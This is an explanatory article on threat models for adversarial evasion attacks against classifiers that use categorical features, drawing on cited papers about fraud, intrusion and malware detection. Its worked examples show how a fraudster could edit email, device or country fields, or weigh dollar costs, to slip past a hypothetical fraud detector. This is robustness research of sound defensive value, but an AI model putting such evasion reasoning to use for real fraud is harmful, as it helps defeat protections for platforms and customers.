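# Threat models for adversarial attacks on categorical data

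## What a threat model for categorical data specifies

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning classifier is a deliberate change to its input that makes the output wrong. Most research on such attacks developed around images, where an attacker changes pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Many classifiers in fraud detection, network security and medicine instead use categorical features, such as a card type, a log event or a diagnosis code. Each feature takes one value from a finite set with no natural order. An input to such a classifier is called a record, which may be a table row, a transaction, a sequence of log events or the set of signatures that a scanner finds in a program.

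An evasion attack changes a record at prediction time so that the classifier gets it wrong. Whether the attack works depends on what the attacker may do. A threat model is a written statement of the assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, feedback, capability and budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives a reason to write one that applies even to people who do not work on security. Without a threat model, a claim that a classifier is robust is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because nobody has settled which attacks count.

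A hypothetical fraud detector shows how much depends on these assumptions. It adds up points for four features and flags any record with 6 points or more.

| Feature | Values and points |
|---|---|
| Account type | new 3, established 0 |
| Email | disposable 2, free 1, corporate 0 |
| Device | emulator 2, phone 0 |
| Billing country | A 1, B 0 |

A fraudster uses a new account, a disposable email address, an emulator (software that imitates a phone) and billing country A. This record scores 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, and the detector flags it. The four features allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 different records.

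### Turning categories into numbers

Most models compute with numbers, so someone has to convert the categories first. The obvious way is to number them 1, 2, 3, but this can mislead because the integers are only labels. In an example from *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (Guo and Berkhahn, 2016), 1, 2 and 3 stand for red, blue and yellow, but this does not mean that blue is bigger than red or that the average of red and yellow is blue.

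One-hot encoding avoids the false order by turning a feature with m categories into m columns, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. In the fraud detector, disposable email becomes (1, 0, 0), free becomes (0, 1, 0) and corporate becomes (0, 0, 1). The whole record takes nine columns, which allow 512 patterns of zeros and ones, but only 24 of those patterns represent records.

An embedding replaces each category with a short list of numbers that a neural network learns. Guo and Berkhahn show that this is equivalent to adding a linear layer on top of the one-hot columns and using the layer's weights as the lists. In their main example, a sales forecast for a German retail chain, each of 1,115 stores is represented by ten numbers.

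The set of possible inputs is finite whichever encoding the model uses. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) write the categorical part of a record as an element of the product $\mathcal{C} = \mathcal{C}_1 \times \cdots \times \mathcal{C}_m$, meaning one choice from each feature's list of categories. The encoded vectors lie in a continuous space, but almost no points in that space correspond to a record.

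### Why a small distance does not carry over from images

The standard threat model for images allows any changed image $x'$ within a small distance of the original $x$, so that $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ for some distance measure $D$. The permitted images form a ball around the original. A common choice for $D$ is the ℓ∞ distance, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. As Carlini and colleagues explain, this threat model also assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so a changed prediction must be a mistake.

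A categorical feature cannot be changed by a small amount. Moving a one-hot feature from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0] produces a large, fixed Euclidean distance, as He and colleagues point out, while a far smaller change to a numerical feature can often flip the same prediction. The one-hot distance is √2 for any two different categories. Under the ℓ∞ distance, every swap of a category changes some column by exactly 1, so a ball with a radius below 1 around the fraudster's record contains no other record, and a ball of radius 1 contains all 24. No radius therefore allows the mild changes while excluding the drastic ones.

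An attack that ignores the one-hot constraint ends up at points that are not valid records. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, gives the example of a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran HopSkipJumpAttack, a method from the image literature, against a network-intrusion classifier. With no limit on its changes, the attack put values as high as 247,739 into the connection-state columns, where only 0 and 1 are valid. The paper counts a one-hot feature as broken if it has a value other than 0 or 1, more than one active column, or no active column.

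Embeddings define distances between categories. Guo and Berkhahn's embeddings place categories close together when they have similar effects on the prediction. For 10,000 random pairs of stores, the learned distance rose roughly in line with the average difference in the predicted output. A short step in such a space therefore tends to change the prediction very little, which makes it a poor description of what an attacker would try. The distance also doesn't measure how hard the swap would be in real life. For example, getting a real phone is no easier when the model treats phones and emulators alike.

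The usual replacement is the ℓ0 distance, which counts changed features. Carlini and colleagues already suggested it for binary features. Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, call it the most intuitive limit for categorical data and compare it to a genome in which only a few nucleotides mutate. The distance must count features, not one-hot columns, because one change of category flips two columns, as Silva and colleagues note.

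Counting the changed fields restores a sensible notion of a small change, but even a small change can alter the correct label. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". This is the smallest possible edit, yet a model that then rejects the application is probably right. Fraud detection is an easier case, because changing the email address on a transaction doesn't change whether the card was stolen. In credit scoring and diagnosis, the fields are themselves the evidence for the label, so anyone who reports a successful attack should explain why the correct label stayed the same.

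### The parts of a threat model

The two standard goals are an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and a targeted attack, which succeeds only if it predicts the particular class the attacker wants. With only two classes, these goals are the same for any given record, but the direction still matters. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program classified as harmless, not the reverse. The choice of goal also affects which records an experiment counts. When Silva and colleagues chose benign traffic as the target, 263 of their 1,000 sampled records were already in that class, which left 737 to attack.

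A threat model also specifies the stage at which the attacker acts. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates attacks during training, which corrupt the data or the model, from attacks on a model already in use, which include evasion. *CatBack* (2025) describes a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants training records containing a hidden trigger, built from any mixture of categorical and numerical features, and later presents the trigger to cause an error. This requires control over both training and prediction inputs, whereas an evasion attacker changes only the record submitted for prediction.

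Knowledge and capability are easy to confuse. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes what the attacker has access to from what the attacker can alter. A fraudster may know exactly how many points a model deducts for a new account but be unable to make the account older. Knowledge of the model ranges from none to white-box access, where the attacker can read its parameters. Knowledge of the domain, meaning what the fields stand for and which rules link them, is separate. Feedback is what the attacker receives after submitting a record: a confidence for each class, only the predicted class, or nothing.

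The literature does not use the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" consistently. NIST counts the ability to query a model as a capability, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues treat it as a kind of knowledge and use "capabilities" for the attacker's methods, such as following gradients. Here, capability means only which features the attacker can change. The mutability mask lists those features, and the edit budget is the maximum number of them that the attacker may change in one record.

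*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) has a fairly complete statement of this kind. Its targets are pretrained models that read a set of labelled example rows along with each new row. The attacker might want a loan application approved, can read both the weights and the example rows, and may alter only the new row, within limits such as a salary that cannot be negative. For the fraud detector, a full statement could look like this:

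| Part | Assumption in the fraud example |
|---|---|
| Goal | the flagged record passes as legitimate |
| Stage | prediction only |
| Knowledge | all point values and the threshold |
| Feedback | not needed, since the attacker can compute the score |
| Capability | can change email, device and country, but not account type |
| Budget | two edits |

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the original record, $y$ for its true class, $f$ for the classifier and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for the record that does the most damage among those allowed:

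$$\max_{x' \in F(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

Everything that sets one threat model apart from another as to permitted changes sits in $F(x)$, the feasible set. A record $x'$ belongs to it when three conditions hold:

- $x'$ lies in $V$, the set of records that satisfy every validity constraint, a validity constraint being a rule that all genuine records obey whoever produced them;
- $x'$ agrees with $x$ on every feature outside the mutability mask $M$;
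- $x'$ differs from $x$ in at most $k$ features, where $k$ is the edit budget.

Published threat models differ mainly in how much of this they specify. Xu and colleagues maximise the loss over a space of allowed records, with a cap on changed features, and define that space separately for each application. For sentiment analysis, it consists of sentences in which synonyms have replaced some words. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, maximise the classifier's confidence in a wrong class and limit only the number of changed features. In the notation above, $V$ is then every combination of categories and $M$ is every feature. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which concerns attackers who see only the predicted class, adds a valid set to the objective but gives little general description of what belongs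 in it.

An attacker raises the loss only to achieve some other goal. A fraudster, for example, gains no more from a score of 3 than from a score of 5. Carlini and colleagues therefore list two common measures of robustness: the worst loss an attacker can cause within a given budget, and the smallest change that produces an error. Both are hard to compute exactly for a realistic model, though for 24 records they can be worked out by hand in a minute.

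### The fraud detector under four threat models

Suppose first that the attacker may change up to two features to any values. The attacker can then reach 14 other records, five with one edit and nine with two. Changing the account from new to established lowers the score from 8 to 5, which is enough to evade. No other single edit evades, since the next best, a corporate address or a real phone, lowers the score only to 6. Eight of the nine two-edit records also evade. The exception, free email with country B, scores 6. In total, 9 of the 14 records evade.

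Two facts about the world also limit the fraudster's edits. The fraudster cannot turn a new account into an established one, and the platform attaches a corporate email address only to established accounts. These limits leave six records within two edits, and no single edit evades detection. Two of the six records still evade it, both with a score of 5. The fraudster reaches one by switching to a free address and a real phone, and the other by switching to a real phone and country B.

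The two facts do different work, which becomes visible when each applies alone.

| Constraints | Records within two edits | Records that evade | Fewest edits to evade | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Corporate email requires an established account | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Account type cannot change | 9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The detector is the same in every row, but the claim that no single edit can get this record past it is false in the first two rows and true in the last two. The claim is therefore incomplete unless it states the constraints. A smaller number of evading records doesn't make the detector safe, because a fraudster needs only one, and with a budget of two edits, at least one exists in every row.

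The rule about corporate addresses excludes records that could not exist for anyone, such as a new account with a corporate address. Freezing the account type excludes records that this attacker cannot produce. For example, an established account with a disposable address is a valid record, and honest customers may have one, but this fraudster cannot produce it. Zeng and colleagues treat feasibility and attacker capability as separate constraints and enforce each with its own mechanism. A record must satisfy both to belong to the feasible set.

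A web form record is almost the same as the real thing behind it, but a model for software takes as input a vector computed from a program, and the attacker has to deliver an actual program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls the set of vectors the feature space and the set of actual objects the problem space, and studies when an adversarial vector has a matching real object. For software, a record could exist only if some working program produces its features.

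The answers to the two questions also change for different reasons. If the fraudster starts buying aged accounts from other criminals, the mask widens but the corporate-email rule does not change. The second row of the table then applies to the detector instead of the last, and one edit is enough to evade it. If the platform instead begins to accept corporate addresses on new accounts, the rule disappears but the mask does not change. The third row then applies, where four records evade the detector and each still needs two edits.

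## How many edits an attacker may make and what they cost

A budget of two edits means little until the threat model defines an edit. Bao and colleagues do this with a grid of binary indicators, in which $b_i^j$ equals 1 when feature $i$ takes its $j$-th category and 0 otherwise. An attack can change the grid in three ways:

- An insertion changes an indicator from 0 to 1.
- A deletion changes an indicator from 1 to 0.
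- A substitution does both within one feature, so that one category replaces another.

A field such as card type always has exactly one value, so only a substitution leaves a valid record. Insertion and deletion make sense where a slot can be empty. In Bao and colleagues' malware data, each record shows which of 5,000 signatures a program contains, and the attacker can add or remove a signature. Their health records have room for 200 visits, so an insertion could fill an empty slot in the record of a patient with fewer.

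A substitution uses one unit of the edit budget, even though it flips two indicators. In a sequence, if an extra log event shifts every later event by one position, counting changes by position gives many changes for one insertion.

### How many records a budget allows

Suppose a record has $n$ features with $m$ categories each. To make exactly $k$ substitutions, the attacker chooses $k$ of the features and then one of $m-1$ new categories for each. With a budget of $B$ edits, the number of records within reach, including the original, is

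$$\sum_{k=0}^{B}\binom{n}{k}(m-1)^k$$

When features have different numbers of categories, the number of records an attacker can reach by changing a given set of features is the product of the numbers of alternative categories for those features. In the fraud detector example, 5 records differ from the original by one edit, 9 by two, 7 by three and 2 by four. Together with the original, these make up all 24 possible records.

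In the intrusion-prevention data that Bao and colleagues use, each record is a sequence of 20 log events, and the attacker can replace any event with one of 1,103 candidates.

| Exact number of edits | Ways to choose the positions | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,060 |
| 2 | 190 | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 4,845 | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 15,504 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

At a million model evaluations per second, checking every possible single edit would take about 0.02 seconds, and checking every set of five edits would take about 800,000 years. Most of the growth comes from choosing the replacement values. An attacker who already knew which five positions to change would still face 1,103⁵ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵. Xu and colleagues give the same growth for an exhaustive search over features already chosen, with the number of categories raised to the power of the budget.

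In the malware data, each of the 5,000 signatures is either present or absent, so an attacker chooses only which ones to flip. There are still about 6.9 × 10⁴⁰ ways to flip exactly 14 of them. All these figures count combinations of categories, many of which may not correspond to any real program or log.

### What NP-hardness implies for one record

Bao and colleagues describe the search for the best attack as an NP-hard knapsack problem, a claim they credit to Wang and colleagues (2020). In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack as much value as possible under a weight limit. Here the items are edits, the value is the damage to the prediction, and the limit is the budget. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

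Choosing the best edits against the fraud detector is easy. Each edit removes a fixed number of points and uses one unit of budget, so the attacker can sort the edits by points and take the largest. The choice is harder when edits use different amounts of budget, or when the effect of one edit depends on the others, as it usually does in a neural network.

NP-hardness describes the worst case across a family of problems, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular record is hard to attack. One edit may be enough, and there are only 22,060 single edits to try in the log data. The attacker also doesn't need to find the best attack, since any edited record that the model misclassifies is enough. Bao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 92% of the log records with at most five changes, after an average of 111 model evaluations.

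The size of the space is a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker. A failed attack has searched only a tiny part of the space, so its failure is weak evidence that no evading record exists. To prove that none exists, the defender has to check the whole space or use some structure in the model that rules out large parts of it at once.

### One category change in different distances

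Many attack programs written for images take their budget as a distance between encoded vectors. A substitution raises one one-hot column by 1 and lowers another by 1, which gives these distances:

| Measure | One changed feature | $k$ changed features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, the largest change in any column | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2, the Euclidean distance | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √(2k) |
| ℓ1, the sum of the changes | 2 | 2k |
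| Number of changed columns | 2 | 2k |
| Number of changed features | 1 | k |

If every feature is categorical, ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances are edit counts on another scale. For example, an ℓ1 budget of 4 allows two substitutions. But if the record also has features with numerical values from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget large enough for one substitution also lets two numerical features move across their entire range. He et al. conclude that an attack with such a budget must either severely restrict the categorical changes or allow disproportionately large perturbations.

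Any substitution in a one-hot encoding has an ℓ∞ distance of 1, so an attack with a budget of 0.1 can't change a category, however many steps it takes. The active column stays at 0.9 or above and every other column at 0.1 or below, so rounding restores the original category. Choosing the column with the highest value does the same for any budget $\epsilon$ below 0.5, because $1-\epsilon$ is then larger than $\epsilon$.

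This derivation assumes plain one-hot columns. Numbering the $m$ categories instead, and rescaling the numbers to run from 0 to 1, puts neighbouring categories $1/(m-1)$ apart. A budget of 0.1 then allows a step to a neighbour if the feature has at least 11 categories, although which categories are neighbours is arbitrary. Dividing each one-hot column by its standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, increases the size of a substitution to at least 2.

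The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks for tabular data. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks, several of which work within an ℓ∞ limit, on eleven tabular datasets. A related paper, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), uses one-hot columns so that the attacks can compute distances. With that encoding, a valid substitution needs a limit of at least 1. If a benchmark set the limit at 0.3, an attack would either leave the categories unchanged or end at a point such as (0.3, 0.7, 0), which is not a valid record. A good robustness score at that limit would therefore not be evidence of robustness against an attacker who swaps categories.

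In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) avoid this by applying the ℓ∞ limit only to ordered features, each of which may move by at most one-thirtieth of its range. A categorical feature may switch to any valid category, and a separate step keeps the number of changed features low. For comparison, they also run an ordinary gradient attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 100, which is too high to restrict the categories.

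### Prices instead of counts

Counting features treats every edit as equally hard. Suppose the fraudster can now buy an aged account for 100 dollars, a real phone for 30 dollars, a card billed in country B for 20 dollars and a free email address for 10 cents. A corporate address is unavailable at any price. The detector still flags records with 6 points or more, and these are some of the ways past it:

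| Changes | Edits | Score | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged account | 1 | 5 | 100.00 |
| Free email, real phone | 2 | 5 | 30.10 |
| Real phone, country B | 2 | 5 | 50.00 |
| Free email, real phone, country B | 3 | 4 | 50.10 |

The most expensive attack in the table takes one edit, and the cheapest takes two. A defender who plans for one edit is therefore preparing for the wrong attack if the fraudster has 40 dollars and would choose the cheapest. The mutability mask is a special case of the price list in which anything the attacker cannot change has an infinite price.

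Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that cost should replace distance as the main limit on attackers of tabular data. It is hard to say whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, but it certainly costs the attacker something. Their threat model adds up a price for each changed feature and compares the total with a budget $\epsilon$:

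$$c(x,x')=\sum_i c_i(x_i,x'_i)\le\epsilon$$

The prices need not be symmetric, so a change in one direction may cost more than its reversal.

One of their experiments uses the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, which has about 600,000 transactions. They price a change of device type at 10 cents, a change of email domain at 20 cents and a change of payment-card type at 20 dollars. Each is one edit, but the most expensive costs 200 times as much as the cheapest. On average across three kinds of model, their attack succeeded on 45% of records with a budget of 10 dollars, which is too little to change the card type. With 30 dollars, enough to change all three features, it succeeded on 57%. Most of the successful attacks therefore needed only changes to device type and email domain, which together cost 30 cents.

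### What the attacker stands to gain

A fixed budget still assumes that the attacker would spend the same amount on every record. Kireev and colleagues' second threat model subtracts the cost from the gain $g$, for example the money a fraudulent transaction brings in:

$$u(x')=g(x')-c(x,x')$$

The attacker goes ahead only if this utility reaches some minimum profit $\tau$. If the edits don't change the gain, this rule gives each record its own budget of $g(x)-\tau$. In the fraud example, the cheapest evasion costs 30.10 dollars. A transaction worth 25 dollars is not worth disguising, even though the detector would let the disguised version through, while a transaction worth 500 dollars leaves a profit of 469.90 dollars.

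Kireev and colleagues tested defences under both threat models using adversarial training, which means training the classifier on records that an attack has modified. When they trained against an attacker with a fixed budget, that kind of attacker made a substantial profit only by spending more than the defender had assumed. On a dataset of home-loan applications, the same training gave little protection against attackers who weigh cost against gain, and in some settings it raised their profit. Training against the gain-aware attacker improved robustness to both kinds, so they recommend it when the defender doesn't know which kind to expect.

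They also compare these defences with a much simpler one, blanking out every feature the attacker can change. For detecting Twitter bots, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more elaborate defence could hardly do better. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the fraud data and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loan data, where random guessing scores 50.1%. A defence based on prices is worth having only if it is more accurate than this baseline.

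### A price for each pair of categories

A single price for "change the email domain" is still crude, because some domains are much easier to get than others. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, give each feature a cost matrix, whose entry $C_i^{jk}$ is the price of moving feature $i$ from category $j$ to category $k$. The price of staying put is zero, and the price of an impossible move is infinite. These are some of their prices:

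| Dataset | Change | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, card transactions | to a Yahoo email address | 0.12 |
| | to an EarthLink email address | 50 |
| | to a Visa or Mastercard | 20 |
| Bank Account Fraud, credit applications | from a paid to a free email address | 0.10 |
| | from a free to a paid email address | 10 |
| Credit, simulated card purchases | to a merchant in another city | 0.10 per km |

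The matrix can be expressed as weights on the one-hot columns. The current category's column has a weight of 0, and every other column has a weight equal to the price of changing to that category. A substitution changes the current column from 1 to 0 and the new one from 0 to 1, so the weighted ℓ1 distance equals the price of the change. The 2022 training method instead multiplied half the ordinary ℓ1 distance by the price of the cheapest available change. Under that method, with the prices above, the EarthLink address would also cost 12 cents or less.

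The defence starts with a neural network that learns an embedding for each category. Training alternates between fitting the rest of the network to unmodified records and adjusting the embeddings to reduce the loss on attacked records. The defence then merges embeddings that lie close together and trains decision trees on the result. The embeddings are called universal because other kinds of model can use them without adversarial training of their own.

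The merging step matters because a decision tree can separate two categories no matter how close their embeddings are. In a test of boosted stumps (ensembles of one-split trees) on the Bank Account Fraud data, merging with a suitable threshold raised accuracy under attack from 48.3% to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on unmodified records from 74.9% to 71.6%.

The main results use attack budgets of $10 on IEEE-CIS, $1 on Bank Account Fraud and $100 on Credit. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unmodified records, then the percentage accuracy under attack. LightGBM is a widely used program for boosted trees.

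| Dataset | Model | Ordinary training | Robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Random forest | 83.6 / 48.0 | 81.0 / 81.0 |
| | LightGBM | 81.2 / 53.9 | 79.3 / 78.5 |
| Bank Account Fraud | Random forest | 72.3 / 42.8 | 65.8 / 65.8 |
| | LightGBM | 74.1 / 49.2 | 68.1 / 67.5 |
| Credit | Random forest | 78.0 / 55.2 | 73.4 / 66.7 |
| | LightGBM | 83.1 / 69.9 | 79.6 / 72.5 |

The classes were balanced, so random guessing would score about 50%, and several ordinary models do no better than that under attack. The gain from the embeddings is large on IEEE-CIS but much less convincing on Credit. On Credit, the embeddings raised the accuracy of CatBoost, a third tree model, from 71.7% to 71.9% under attack and lowered it by 3.6 points on unmodified records. The attack is a heuristic search, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than these figures.

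In the same experiments, Kireev and colleagues used an earlier method to train boosted stumps to resist changes measured by plain ℓ1 distance. This protection did not carry over to an attacker with a budget in dollars. On IEEE-CIS, these stumps scored 11.1% under the 10-dollar attack, compared with 66.3% for stumps with robust embeddings.

The prices also affect the neural networks' accuracy. On IEEE-CIS, accuracy drops steeply as the attacker's budget rises towards 1 dollar, because cheap email addresses become affordable. It then levels off and drops again once the attacker can afford the expensive ones. An address that fraudsters cannot afford is useful evidence that a customer is honest, and a defence that takes prices into account can keep using that evidence.

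### Where the prices come from and what happens when they are wrong

Kireev and colleagues took some prices from online shops that sell email accounts and from darknet markets for stolen cards, and made rough assumptions for others. In the 2022 loan experiment, they priced a forged document, such as a university diploma, at 1,000 dollars as an example. For moving to another city in the Credit data, they used an estimated fare, assuming that the fraudster physically travels there.

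If the defender never overestimates the attacker's costs, every record the attacker can afford is also affordable at the estimated costs. A classifier that withstands all attacks affordable at those estimates therefore withstands the real attacker too, so the defender needs only a lower bound on each cost, as Kireev and colleagues point out. Estimates that are too low reduce accuracy, however, because the classifier learns to ignore evidence that the attacker could not have faked.

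A guarantee based on cost fails when the estimated prices are too high. At the prices in the fraud example, no attack costs less than 30 dollars. If the price of an aged account falls from 100 dollars to 25, that claim becomes false, and the cheapest attack is a single edit to a feature that had looked safe. The two papers by Kireev's group show how much price estimates can vary for the same data. In the 2022 paper, any change of email domain on IEEE-CIS cost 20 cents, so an attacker with 1 dollar could switch to any domain. In the 2023 paper, the price ranged from 12 cents to 50 dollars, and some domains were unavailable to any attacker.

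Adding up prices record by record can also overstate the attacker's costs. A fraudster who buys a phone for 30 dollars and uses it for 100 transactions pays 30 cents per transaction, but the sum counts the full 30 dollars each time. A defender who relies on it may therefore dismiss an attack as too expensive when the attacker can afford it.

Neither paper measures how robustness changes as individual prices become less accurate. The main limitation stated in the 2022 paper is that its method needs correct costs, budgets and gains, and Kireev and colleagues exclude incorrect cost models from the scope of the 2023 paper. The nearest evidence concerns an incorrect budget in the 2022 experiments, where an attacker with 1,000 dollars made a high profit against a classifier trained for a budget of 10 dollars.

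Ben-Tov and colleagues don't use prices, because someone has to set them by hand for every new domain. They instead limit how many features can change and how much ordered features can change, both of which a program can compute from the data. This makes their attack easy to apply to other domains, but it brings back the original problem that a new email address and a new payment card count as one change each.

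How accurate the prices need to be depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. In the 2022 loan data, the gain is the size of the loan, and successful attacks made an average profit of 400,000 to 600,000 dollars. Changing every alterable feature other than income and credit scores would cost about 4,340 dollars at the listed prices, so doubling all the prices would hardly affect the attacker's decision. For a card purchase worth 35 dollars, a 5-dollar error in the price of a phone could determine whether the fraud is worth committing.

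## What the attacker knows about the model, the data and the domain

A budget limits the edits an attacker can make, but the attacker still has to find the ones that work. Papers on adversarial attacks usually describe the attacker's knowledge on a single scale from white box to black box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the results. "Grey box" covers everything in between. This scale doesn't suit attackers who know a lot about one part of a system and nothing about another, so it helps to treat five kinds of knowledge separately.

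| Knowledge | In the fraud example |
|---|---|
| Model internals | the points for each category and the threshold |
| Model outputs | the score of a transaction, or only whether the platform accepts it |
| Training data | past transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate |
| Feature set and encoding | that the detector looks at the device and has a separate category for emulators |
| Domain rules | that a corporate address requires an established account |

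### Knowing the model without the rules, or the rules without the model

Suppose the platform gives an outside auditor the full table of points. The auditor knows that a fraudster can't change the account type, but doesn't know the rule about corporate addresses. The auditor's best two-edit attack is to switch to a corporate address and a real phone, which lowers the score from 8 to 4. The attack is useless because the rule makes such a record impossible. A defender facing a new kind of threat may also know the model but not all the rules of the domain.

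The fraudster has never seen the points but knows the rule. That leaves three records that use both edits, and two of them evade the detector. If the platform shows whether it has accepted a transaction, the fraudster evades the detector by the second attempt.

Knowledge of the training data is also separate from knowledge of the features. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that an organisation may store its training data as raw network packets and compute the features only when it trains or runs the detector. An intruder who copies the data then still has to guess the features. An expert who has never seen the data, however, can guess that a detector probably uses the duration of each connection.

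An attacker can also use one kind of knowledge to gain another. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how researchers attacked the phishing detector built into Google's Chrome browser. The researchers at first knew nothing about the model or its features, but the detector ran on the user's own computer, so they could test as many web pages as they liked. They worked out the algorithm, its parameters and the most important features, then disguised a malicious page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A threat model should therefore state how much feedback an attacker can collect as well as what the attacker knows at the start.

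### Ten scenarios with less and less knowledge

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) varies three of the five kinds of knowledge, plus access to outputs, across ten scenarios. The letters A to E describe the attacker's access to the model and the data.

| Scenario | Access to the model | Access to data |
|---|---|---|
| A | weights, gradients and outputs | full training set |
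| B | outputs only | full training set |
| C | none | full training set |
| D | none | part of the training set, for example 10% |
| E | none | other data from the same distribution |

Each lettered threat model has two versions, and the attacker knows the domain rules in the first (A1, B1 and so on) but not in the second (A2, B2 and so on). B is defined as giving the attacker only a yes-or-no answer, but the attack used for it reads the model's probabilities, so the results describe an attacker who can see those probabilities.

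The experiments cover three kinds of neural network and three datasets: loans from Lending Club, web addresses that may be phishing, and network traffic that may come from a botnet. Every attacked record belongs to the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses. The main attack, CAA, tries gradient methods before a slower evolutionary search. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as a failure.

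These results are for RLN, one of the networks, with ordinary training. Each figure is the percentage of records the model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The figures for B2 come from separate runs of the evolutionary search without the rules.

| Scenario | Loans, rules known | Loans, rules unknown | Web addresses, rules known | Web addresses, rules unknown |
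|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 68.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| A | 0.1 | 54.2 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 54.2 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| C | 18.5 | 67.3 | 39.7 | 43.1 |
| D | 30.9 | 67.9 | 53.3 | 58.9 |
| E | 23.1 | 68.0 | 51.8 | 53.0 |

On the loan data, knowing the rules helps an attacker far more than knowing the model. An attacker who knows the rules but sees only the model's scores reduces accuracy from 68.1% to 0.6%. Without the rules, the gradient methods don't reduce accuracy at all, and the drop to 54.2% in A2 comes entirely from the evolutionary search.

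Simonetto and colleagues' own figures for web addresses don't support their conclusion that the attacker "absolutely needs domain knowledge" on all three datasets. When the attacker doesn't know the rules, accuracy under attack rises by only 10 points in scenario A and by about one point in E. For another network, VIME, attackers in E did slightly better without the rules. Domain knowledge probably matters more for the loan data because several of the loan rules require one feature to equal a formula computed from others, so almost any uninformed change breaks them. The web address rule that the hostname can't be longer than the whole address is much easier to satisfy by accident.

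In the version without domain knowledge, the attacker loses both the rules for valid records and the mutability mask, which shows which features are immutable. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of not knowing which records are valid from the effect of not knowing which features can't be changed.

The letters don't form a strict order of difficulty either. Attackers in E, with none of the original training data, usually did better than attackers in D, who had a tenth of it. For web addresses, a tenth is fewer than 900 records, so the size of the sample may matter more than where it came from.

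On the botnet data, the attack with full knowledge reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8%, but no attack in C, D or E changed any network's accuracy. RLN's accuracy was 94.0% even in B1, but it fell to 1.0% when the attacker had four times as many model evaluations per record.

Adversarial training makes some of this knowledge less useful to the attacker. After such training, RLN's accuracy on loans was 70.7% without an attack, 70.1% in C1 and 66.1% in A1. The training helped VIME much less, and its accuracy was 38.1% in C1 and 14.7% in A1.

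All these attacks had to stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Swapping one plain one-hot category for another exceeds that distance, so if the limit applied to such columns, no attack could have changed a category. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of attacker knowledge than about categorical edits. The scheme also assumes that every attacker knows the feature set, although Simonetto and colleagues note that lenders compute many features that applicants never see.

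### Power over five parts of an intrusion detector

Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attacker who already controls a device inside an organisation's network and wants to avoid detection. They define the attacker's "power" over five elements of the detector and judge how realistic each level is.

| Element | Levels of power | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | none, read, write | reliable access is not very realistic |
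| Feature set | none, partial, full | partial knowledge is realistic, and complete ignorance is unlikely |
| Detection model | none, partial, full | any knowledge of its internals is unlikely |
| Oracle, meaning feedback from the detector | none, limited, unlimited | motivated attackers may get a few uncertain answers |
| Manipulation depth | real traffic or the feature vector | attackers change real traffic |

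Feedback from the detector is harder to get than most papers assume. Every test sends suspicious traffic through a network that may have other defences, so a careful attacker sends few tests and spreads them over days or weeks. The detector also sends its alerts to the security staff, so the attacker doesn't see them. An attacker can learn the result if the system automatically blocks the traffic it flags. They could also learn it by getting into the administrator's console, but Apruzzese and colleagues consider that unlikely.

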